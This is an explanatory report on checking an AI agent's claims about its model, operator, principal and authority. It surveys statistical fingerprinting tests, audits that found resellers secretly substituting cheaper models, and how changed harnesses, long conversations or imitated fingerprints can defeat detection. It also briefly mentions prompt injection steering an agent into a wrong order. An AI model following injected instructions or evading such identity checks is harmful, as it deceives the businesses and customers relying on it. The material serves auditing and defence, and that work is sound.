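# Verifying which model an AI agent runs on and whom it acts for

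## What an AI agent claims about itself, and what would count as evidence

An AI agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. People and firms use agents to buy, book, negotiate and write for them. A shop, bank or other agent dealing with such an agent has to decide how far to believe its claims about the model it runs on, the company that runs it, the customer it acts for and what it is allowed to do. Methods for checking these claims come from fields that rarely interact, including statistics, forensic linguistics, hardware security, cryptography and contract law.

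Suppose a purchasing agent writes to a furniture supplier about some desks. It claims that it runs on model M, that company O operates it, that it is buying for firm P, and that it may spend up to $5,000. P is the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. O is the operator, the firm that runs the agent; a large company may be its own operator, while a small one will probably rent the service. The provider, which the message does not mention, is the company that serves M's answers to O, either M's developer or a reseller. The supplier is the relying party, which must decide whether to believe these claims and ship the desks.

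### Five claims, each of which can fail alone

Besides making four explicit statements, the message implies that the program sending it is the agent in question and not a copy. Any of these five claims can be false while the other four are true.

| Claim | How it can fail while the others hold |
|---|---|
| Model and version | O pays a reseller for M, and the reseller serves something cheaper |
| Running instance | A test copy that O forgot to switch off sends the order |
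| Operator | O sold the service to another company last month, and the messages still carry the old name |
| Principal | The real buyer is firm Q, which has approved $5,000 and wants P's trade discount |
| Authority | P set the limit at $2,000, or withdrew its approval yesterday |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products, draw nearly the same lines. They separate the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or firm has delegated, and they point out how little the usual document for each proves about the rest. A model card, in which a developer describes a model, carries no guarantee that the model behind a given service is the one on the card. A workload credential, which a company's infrastructure issues to a running process, shows that a trusted process is on the line and leaves open what that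 process will do next. (The difference between a program and its running instance gives standards writers a good deal of trouble.)

All five claims can be true of an order that P never wanted. Suppose the agent, while comparing desks, follows instructions hidden in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. It could then order the wrong desks even though M, O, P, the process and the spending limit are all as stated.

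False names are already common. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, using data from the security vendor Cequence, that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October 2026 under the name of a widely used consumer agent. These visits were about one and a half times as numerous as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. All of them went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because attackers were testing stolen passwords in bulk. At a large telecom carrier, by contrast, automated traffic presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser while it signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. This traffic appeared the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent.

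### Who is this, what may it do, whose act was it

Security engineers distinguish authentication from authorization. The digital identity *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as a claimant's proof that it possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, belonging to a known account. Authorization is the decision to grant access. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that knowing which software makes a request reveals very little about whether it should be allowed to make it. Flanagan adds that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning the name of the person who gave it.

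The third question, attribution, arises after the transaction. Suppose the supplier has confirmed that the message came from O and that P's limit was $5,000, and it ships $4,800 worth of desks. Six weeks later P refuses to pay, saying it had asked O's agent only for a quotation. As far as the supplier could see, it got authentication and authorization right on the day. It now needs records that a third party can examine and that neither O nor P can plausibly disown. Engineers call this second property non-repudiation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), puts identification, authentication, authorization and non-repudiation under separate headings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats verifying an agent during a transaction and attributing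 its actions later as distinct functions of an identifier, and adds a third, letting somebody intervene when the system malfunctions.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant acts on Amazon's site for its users, raised the questions of how Amazon could identify the assistant and whose access it was. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the label by which a program identifies itself to a website) that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. When the case reached a federal appeals court in August 2026, the judges had to decide whose access it had been. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they held that it was the user's and not Perplexity's.

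### Who needs which answer

A customer who pays for a model cares mainly that it is the one advertised. In model substitution, a service delivers a different model, or a cheaper version, under the advertised name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from, and found that 187 research papers had used them. It also audited three of the services at 24 endpoints, each an address that offers one named model. Eleven endpoints failed a check of their model fingerprint, a repeatable pattern in a model's outputs that helps to identify it. On a set of medical questions, the official version of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84%, and the three resellers' versions scored about 37%.

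The furniture supplier instead wants to know who will pay and whether that party agreed to the amount. If P's approval is sound, it makes little difference to the supplier whether M or some other model wrote the message. The buyer's name matters only at certain steps. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Pogorelec reports, 85% consisted of reading pages or comparing products, for which a shop needs no identity. About one in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. Asking for proof at every step also puts the privacy of the people behind the agents at risk because, as Flanagan warns, the information that establishes trust in an agent may let different services link one person's activities.

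Suppose instead that the supplier has its own agent, which must decide whether to bargain openly with P's agent or hold back. Knowing which model P's agent runs on might help to predict its behaviour, because models have known habits and weaknesses. But the same model can behave quite differently under different instructions, and can even give different answers to the same input, so a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, as Otsuka and colleagues stress. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes a corresponding separation for banks. It assigns the questions of which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority to the identity layer, and leaves reliability to a separate, bounded claim. The operator's name may be more useful to the selling agent than the model's, because the supplier can complain to the operator if something goes wrong.

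A court needs to establish who gave which instruction and which company's system carried it out. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, Loosemore (2026) warns that many online services treat a logged-in session as proof that the customer acted, although an agent in the customer's own browser may present exactly the same session. Loosemore advises counting a valid session only as evidence that somebody controlled the account.

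Of these positions, the supplier's is the least well served. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's first project to agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they reach. They explicitly leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the project doesn't cover a supplier that receives a message from an unknown purchasing agent.

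### Two kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence is whatever an observer can infer from what an agent writes or does. When a new browser version came out, the telecom carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it, whereas the disguised traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. Such a synchronized update is strong evidence of one operator running many machines, but it isn't proof and doesn't identify the operator. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a fingerprint matching another model supports the conclusion that the reseller switched models but does not prove it. Passing a fingerprint test today also doesn't establish which model the same endpoint will serve next week.

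Cryptographic evidence relies on hash functions, key pairs and digital signatures. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two messages that produce the same string, or a message that produces a string chosen beforehand. A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign an order, O's software computes the hash of the order and combines it with O's private key to produce a digital signature. The supplier hashes the order it received and uses O's public key to check that hash against the signature. If someone has changed $5,000 to $50,000 on the way, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly make a new signature that passes without the private key.

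The check shows only that the holder of a certain private key signed these exact characters. The link from the key to a name has to come from elsewhere. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) gives the example of someone with a working key pair who signs a message claiming to be the President of the United States, and the signature still verifies. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which an organisation that both sides trust signs a statement tying the key to its owner. The supplier then depends on that organisation's care.

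A signed statement can still be false. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes identity tokens, which are signed data records with fields for the agent's model, provider and version. If the agent's operator signs a token naming a particular model, a supplier can confirm that the claim was signed with the operator's key. But if the operator's reseller has quietly switched models, the operator will sign the same token in good faith, and the signature will still verify.

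Many agents carry credentials weaker than a signing key. An API key or bearer token works for anyone who presents it, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, states that such keys "do not prove identity". According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. When several agents share one key, even its rightful owner may be unable to tell afterwards which of them placed an order.

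### Error rates and the base-rate problem

The value of a behavioural test depends on how often it makes mistakes and in which direction. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the test wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of dishonest cases that it misses. Testers can usually lower one rate by moving the score at which the test raises an alarm, but doing so raises the other.

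A customer wants to know the chance that a flagged service is in fact cheating. Calculating it requires the test's detection and false-alarm rates and also the base rate, which is the share of cheats among all the services tested. Suppose 1,000 services sell access to M, and 10 of them substitute another model. A test catches 95% of the substitutions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the honest services.

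| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes the model | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Serves the real model | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The test flags about 59 services, but only 9.5 of them, or 16%, are cheating, because it also flags one in twenty of the 990 honest services. A customer who cancels every flagged contract will be wrong about five times in six, even though most people would call the test 95% accurate. A pass is very informative here, since it leaves about one chance in 1,900 that the service is cheating.

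The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the service substitutes the model, the evidence is a flag, and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. To use it, write the base rate as odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

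Before the test, the odds of substitution are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. For a flag to mean even a 50% chance of substitution at this base rate, the likelihood ratio (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) would have to reach 99. A test that still catches 95% of cheats would then need a false positive rate just under 1%.

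How often a flag is right depends on how many of the services tested are cheating. If half of the 1,000 services were cheating, the test would flag 475 cheats and 25 honest services, so a flag would be right 95% of the time. That share of cheats may be closer to the truth among obscure resellers, but the audit by Zhang and colleagues does not give the base rate directly. Their 45.83% is the share of endpoints that failed a test at three resellers, which they chose for popularity, accessibility and range of models, and they decline to extend it to the other 14 services.

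Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way if it is independent. A second test with a ratio of 19, whose errors have unrelated causes, would raise the probability from 16% to about 78%. Repeating the first test might add almost nothing, because an honest service that triggered it through some unusual setting would probably trigger it again.

The same arithmetic applies to signatures. If O sent the message, a valid signature is nearly certain. An impostor can produce one only with O's private key, so the likelihood ratio is roughly one divided by the chance that an impostor has that key. The ratio is 10,000 if one impostor in 10,000 has the key and 50 if one in 50 does. The signature's mathematics is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from how well O protects its key. NIST observes that people often leave agents' API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files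 and logs, and a signing key stored there would be no safer.

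## Identifying a model from its text

Anyone who can send the purchasing agent questions can study its answers to check its claim that it runs on model M. The checks range from a single question to tests with hundreds of requests and a measured error rate. Most of them suit O better than the furniture supplier, because O rents M from a provider and can send the endpoint any prompts it likes, as often as it likes, while the supplier sees only a few messages about desks.

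### Asking the model its name

A model can state its name only if the name appeared in its training or in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) asked models from many developers questions such as "what model are you?" Only a small subset correctly gave their name or origin, and these often gave just a family name such as Llama, without a version or size. One model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version.

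Other models gave a wrong name. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, Phi-3-mini that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. According to Pasquini and colleagues, this usually happens because developers train on text written by other companies' models, most often OpenAI's. It still happens in newer models. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, queried through DeepSeek's own service, called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A customer who orders DeepSeek and reads "I am ChatGPT" therefore has little reason to suspect the provider of substituting another model.

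A correct name is hardly better evidence. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and quantized copies of them about their identity, 500 times each. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and money and changes the answers slightly. The replies included the family and developer, but answers to questions about size or precision were right less than 5% of the time. So a customer who pays for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and gets the 8-billion one will still read "I am Llama".

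Operators also routinely give their assistants a name in the system prompt, and most models adopt it. In Tian's tests, every substitute used the claimed model's name when the system prompt assigned it. A substitute given the name M is then about as likely to say "I am M" as M itself, so the statement barely changes the odds that the model is M.

Self-reports are still useful because each model tends to repeat the same answer, even when it is wrong. Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly calls itself Phi, so the question separates two otherwise similar models. Pasquini and colleagues therefore kept "Who created you?" among their most useful questions, regardless of whether the answers were true.

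### Two statistical questions

A model picks each word at random according to probabilities it has computed, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Its distribution, meaning how often it gives each answer, identifies the model.

O can use those frequencies in two ways. The first is classification, in which O estimates which model on a list most probably wrote the answers. This can show that the "GPT-5" O rents resembles some cheaper model, but it works poorly for models missing from the list. The second is a two-sample test, in which O collects answers from the suspect endpoint and from a trusted copy of M and tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. This requires no list and can detect a change that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't identify what differs.

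### Which known model is this?

LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues' tool, works by classification. It is named after Nmap, a program that security testers use to identify a remote computer's operating system.

The researchers first looked for questions that different models answer differently but that one model answers similarly under different system prompts and settings. They gathered about 50 candidates, some written by hand and some generated by ChatGPT. These included questions about the model itself, harmful requests (each model words its refusals in its own way), ethical questions, and sentences that switch between languages. A search procedure then picked the eight that worked best together. Some questions that were nearly useless alone improved the set.

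An embedding model then converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network combines the eight question-answer pairs into one result. In the "closed-set" version, the network chooses among 42 model versions. In the "open-set" version, it produces a list of 384 numbers, and the researchers trained it to make these lists similar for answers from the same model and dissimilar for answers from different models. LLMmap compares a new list with those in a database and reports the model whose list is nearest. Anybody can add a newly released model to the database without retraining the network.

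The researchers trained the network on simulated applications. For each of the 42 models, they drew 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software, such as document retrieval. They tested it on combinations that shared no system prompt or template with the training set. The closed-set version identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. The open-set version was 91% accurate, and 81% accurate for a model that was in the database but was not used in training.

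LLMmap had the most difficulty with closely related models. Its accuracy for Llama-3-70B-Instruct was only about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with others such as Smaug, which another company had made by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct (training it further on a smaller set of examples). *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on a harder task, tracing 22 suspect models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11. It is evidently much better at recognizing a model in its database than at recognizing that model's descendants.

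In July 2026, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) introduced a cheaper method that relies on language models being bad at random choice. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner wrote ten such tasks, including a coin flip, a random city and a favourite colour, and posed each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 questions with one-word answers. Each model answered each question 30 times, or 15 if it was expensive, and its fingerprint is the table of how often it gave each answer.

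Bruckner compares two fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let R be the reference model's distribution of answers to one question, S the suspect's, and A the average of the two. Then

JSD(R, S) = ½ KL(R‖A) + ½ KL(S‖A), where KL(R‖A) = Σ R(x) · log₂(R(x) / A(x))

and the sum runs over all answers x. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Suppose the reference always says "heads" and the suspect says "heads" half the time. The average is 75% heads, the two KL terms come to 0.415 and 0.208, and the divergence is about 0.31. The distance between two models is the mean over all the questions, and an endpoint passes if its distance from the reference stays under a threshold.

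Bruckner collected 326,047 answers from 165 models for $34.44. The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.14, compared with 0.46 between answers from different models. When Bruckner set the threshold so that false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 questions, which take about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. At a 7.3% error rate, a failed check multiplies the odds of substitution by about 13. But Bruckner measured these rates over every pairing of the 165 models, and most pairs are unrelated. A provider that wants to save money may well substitute a smaller model from the same family as the advertised one, which is harder to detect.

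The same fingerprints matched a model to its documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Nvidia's Nemotron Super, which was built from Llama 3.3, came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, apparently because Nvidia's further training had overwritten the inherited patterns. Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own in-house model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen3 model, about what one expects between two batches of answers from a single model. Bruckner reports this as a statistical resemblance and makes no accusation.

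A model's answers can also depend on which provider serves it. Bruckner examined 34 cases in which two providers served a model under the same name. In ten of them, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The distance between GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI was 0.39. Updated weights or permitted quantization could explain such differences.

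The method also excludes the growing number of models that always reason at length before answering, because their one-word reply depends on hidden reasoning. Tian could not switch off reasoning in either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, so Bruckner's rules would exclude both.

### Does this endpoint match the reference?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the customer's problem as a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, asks for several completions of each, and measures how far apart the two sets are. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

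MMD²(R, S) = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 · E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two answers from the reference, s and s′ are two answers from the suspect, E is the average over many such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar between sets as within them, and the result is zero.

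For a prompt with a one-word answer, k can be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model outputs "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the suspect model outputs each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two suspect answers with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5, so MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two completions have the same token (a word or word fragment).

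With a limited number of answers, the result will rarely be exactly zero even for an honest endpoint. A permutation test shows how large it might be by luck:

1. Compute MMD² from the two sets as collected.
2. Pool all the answers, shuffle them, and deal them out again into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the shuffled sets, and repeat many times, say 1,000.
4. Count the share of shuffles with a value at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

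If the source of an answer makes no difference, the real value should look like the values obtained by shuffling. A customer who rejects equality whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will wrongly flag an honest endpoint about one time in twenty.

The power of a test is the share of real differences it catches. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of ten completions per prompt. Across quantized and watermarked versions of five models, the median power was 77.4%. (A watermark is a deliberate statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text.) The test was much weaker against fp16, a mild reduction in precision that is standard practice. When the researchers compared 13 different models, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1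 70B only 75% of the time, although the 70B model is nearly nine times as large.

They then bought answers from 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the Llama weights, so the researchers had a reference they could trust. They were also lenient, since an endpoint passed if it matched either the full-precision weights or the fp16 version. Eleven of the 31 failed, and no single audit cost more than a dollar. One provider's Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

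The eleven endpoints that failed may still have served Llama. The test would also reject equality if a provider had quantized the weights, added a watermark or handled a sampling setting incorrectly. Only two of the nine companies disclosed an optimization of this kind. Customers may fairly object to undisclosed quantization, even though the underlying model is still Llama.

A missing space can sharply raise the rate at which a test rejects an endpoint. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test rejected one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

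Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, and the prompts can be ordinary user requests. The customer runs an authentic copy of the model and works through these steps for each prompt:

1. Get one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the authentic copy.
2. Score each answer by how surprising it is to the authentic copy. At every token, the copy has ranked all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that actually came next.
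3. Find where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100:

position = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same pot, so every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Over 100 prompts the positions should spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

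ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. The fractions (2i − 1)/(2n) are the values that n perfectly even positions would take, so ω² grows as the real ones bunch together.

Zhu and colleagues tried the rank test on three small models and their quantized versions. They scored it by its average power as the share of requests going to the quantized version rose from none to all. For the 4-bit versions, it scored between 0.39 and 0.64 and always beat the MMD test, though only narrowly for Llama. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it scored 0.049, about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate scores when it can't detect any difference. The method also requires the weights, so a customer can't use it on a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

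Cai and colleagues had already run into the same problem. They trained classifiers on 10,000 texts per model version to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance. They report that the same kind of classifier is about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models and about 80% accurate at distinguishing a larger member of a model family from a smaller one. The MMD test detected 8-bit versions of the smaller models less than a fifth of the time.

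This is much worse than the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, even though both groups used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token completions. The difference may be partly because a median over many models and distortions hides the weak cases. Zhu and colleagues' results on small 8-bit models are consistent with Cai's. For now, it seems safest to assume that text alone will often fail to reveal mild quantization, which is partly why Cai and colleagues turned to hardware-based proof.

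Expense is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) paired the one-word questions with a formal test. They sent an endpoint five multiple-choice questions in a total of 250 requests, compared the answer frequencies with stored reference frequencies, and combined the five p-values into one. They report high detection rates at a 5% significance level across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute, drawn from 16 models. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

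But changing the system prompt or the settings could also make an endpoint fail even if the model was the same, and for some models a minor change was enough. An agent's operator nearly always adds a system prompt, so somebody who can reach M only through the finished agent is in a worse position than O, who can query the bare endpoint.

Silent version updates cause the same kind of false alarm. If M's developer changes the model without renaming it, an honest reseller will fail a test against last month's reference. Gao and colleagues suggest using an endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference, so that the test shows when the service changed. O still has to find out whether the developer or the reseller made the change.

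### Checking the resellers of closed models

For closed models, the only trustworthy reference is the developer's own service, which Zhang and colleagues used in their audit of shadow APIs, published in March 2026. They began with 2,113 papers with released code from two 2024 conferences. Among these, 92 projects called a commercial language model, 21 of them through a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, which led them to the 17 services. Private individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of these, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

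Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three of the services. They ran LLMmap with an updated list of models and Model Equality Testing, and compared benchmark scores with those of the official services. Besides the 11 endpoints that matched the wrong model, three matched the right one at a suspiciously large distance.

Six of the 11 mismatches look like cost-cutting. Two services' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and its DeepSeek-Chat resembled Google's small Gemma 2. Two services appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

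The other five matched a close relative of the advertised model, and the motive is less obvious. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled GPT-4o. In both cases the model detected is more expensive than the one the customer ordered, so confusion between related models is at least as plausible as deceit.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often their tools err by building six endpoints, three that served the claimed model and three that substituted another, and running both tests on them repeatedly. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

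| Test | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutes missed | Effect of a flag on the odds of substitution | Effect of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% | multiplies by 32 | divides by 19 |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% | multiplies by 17 | divides by 5 |

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so false alarms alone can hardly explain 11. But that rate comes from three honest endpoints in a laboratory, and the three substitutions tested copied patterns that the audit had already found. A reseller that uses an unusual system prompt, or substitutes a model the researchers did not think of, may well cause more false alarms and missed substitutions. Providers can also imitate fingerprints, so a pass is weaker evidence when the provider has reason to expect a test.

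All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed LLMmap, even though they did much worse than the official version on medical questions. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, the resellers named the model truthfully, but customers still got something much worse than what they paid for.

Different models can also score almost the same on a benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, so a customer who checked only that benchmark would not have noticed a difference. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. Higher prices did not predict better service, although with only 24 endpoints the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

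### Fingerprints inherited from earlier text

All these methods take their reference from fresh conversations and rely on the assumption that a model keeps its habits as a conversation goes on. Tian tested that assumption in November 2026 with eight-turn dialogues. One model answered the first four turns, then a cheaper one took over with the whole conversation in its context. A classifier tried to detect the switch from the next reply, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of honest replies.

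When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered in its own dialogue, the classifier recognized 97% of its replies as not coming from Claude Sonnet. When it continued a dialogue that Sonnet had begun, the figure fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model in the same family as Sonnet, it fell from 87% to 54%. The effect depended on which model had begun the dialogue. Replies that continued a dialogue begun by GPT-6.1 Sol remained easy to recognize, and DeepSeek's detection rate fell only from 98% to 92%.

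Tian traced the cause by rewriting the earlier turns while keeping the next request the same. Having another model paraphrase them removed much of the effect. When Tian rewrote the same content in the style of a third model, the new replies shifted towards that model. Copying explained very little, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences occurred in the earlier text. The continuing model picks up the style of what it reads, and some of the effect remained six turns later.

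A long conversation also changes the answers of a genuine model. Asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation and 7 in 77% of cases deep in a conversation. An auditor who compared random-number answers from long conversations with a reference from fresh ones would have flagged the real Gemma every time and the real Claude Sonnet 28% of the time. Model Equality Testing with a fresh reference rejected all nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials. A 5% error rate measured on fresh conversations is therefore a poor guide to the error rate when an agent is in the middle of a task.

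Tian addresses this by comparing the suspect reply with reference replies to the same conversation. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the developer's official service four times, scores all five replies for likeness to the claimed model, and ranks them. If the provider is honest, the suspect reply is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the conversation contained. One turn is weak evidence because even an honest reply ranks last a fifth of the time, so the auditor combines several turns. After four turns with Sonnet and Sol as the claimed models, the test flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutes. Four turns require 16 extra calls, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

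The references have to be recent and use the same settings. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the replies, and the test flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions. The auditor also needs the full conversation and access to the official model. O has both, but the supplier has only its own side of the correspondence, without the system prompt or anything else the agent read before writing.

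Tian studied chats. A small trial with an agent-style system prompt and a list of tools gave similar error rates, but the models called a tool in only 1% of replies. A working agent spends much of its time calling tools, and those calls can have identifying patterns of their own.

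## Identifying a model from how its agent works

An agent does most of its work through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as "open this file" or "put this desk in the cart", the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. This causes two problems for tests that rely on text. There may be very little text, because some services return only the structured request when a model calls a tool. Any text that does appear also reflects the harness, which supplies its own instructions, tools and error messages.

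*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) tested ways to identify 24 models working as coding agents. LLMmap, which had picked the right model about 95% of the time in simulated chat applications, was right only 45% to 57% of the time inside three coding harnesses. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing was right 67% to 81% of the time. Some of LLMmap's drop in accuracy may come from its small training set of 20 configurations per model.

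### Habits in the order of actions

An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results on one task. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, reduced the trajectories of ten coding agents to sequences of basic actions such as searching, reading, editing and testing. A classifier given only these sequences matched a new trajectory to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. In Claude 4's trajectories, 60% of transitions between actions went from reading one file to reading another, five times the usual rate. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to tell apart.

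Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 trajectories. They described each agent with eight numbers, including the share of its actions spent reading files, how often it switched between kinds of action, and how often it finished without a passing test. They left out success rates, tool names and the amount of text. They then split 413 code repositories into two halves and computed a profile for every agent in each half. An agent's profile in one half was closest to its own profile in the other half 85.1% of the time, out of 111 candidates.

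That figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice. Each profile averages an agent's work over roughly 200 repositories, much more than an auditor would normally see. The mix of tasks also varied between agents, which may have helped the matching. And because 107 of the 111 agents used the same generic harness, the result shows that models differ within one harness, but not whether a model remains recognizable in another.

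### One model in different harnesses

Changing the harness can greatly change a model's habits. In a generic harness, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the dedicated editing tool and most of the rest through typed commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, it made 92.4% of its edits with the editing tool. Badertdinov and Golubev also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model thinks. From the lowest setting to the highest, Claude Opus 4.8's average number of actions per task rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. An honest provider could therefore alter a model's profile by changing a default setting, without changing the model.

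Oderinwale compared such shifts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the 0-to-1 measure of difference that Bruckner used for one-word answers. The divergence was 0.533 when one model ran in two harnesses and 0.518 between different generations of a model family. The first figure comes from Claude 3.5 alone. One of the two harnesses, Agentless, imposes a nearly fixed sequence of steps, so most pairs of harnesses probably differ less.

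The clearest evidence comes from web browsing. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize six models from their clicks, scrolling, typing and timing on websites. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses a model's sessions or attributes another model's sessions to it. When the classifiers were trained and tested on the same harness, F1 was about 0.80 to 0.83. When they were trained on one harness and tested on the other, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would achieve with six models. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81. So each model has recognizable habits in both harnesses, but a classifier has to learn them separately for each.

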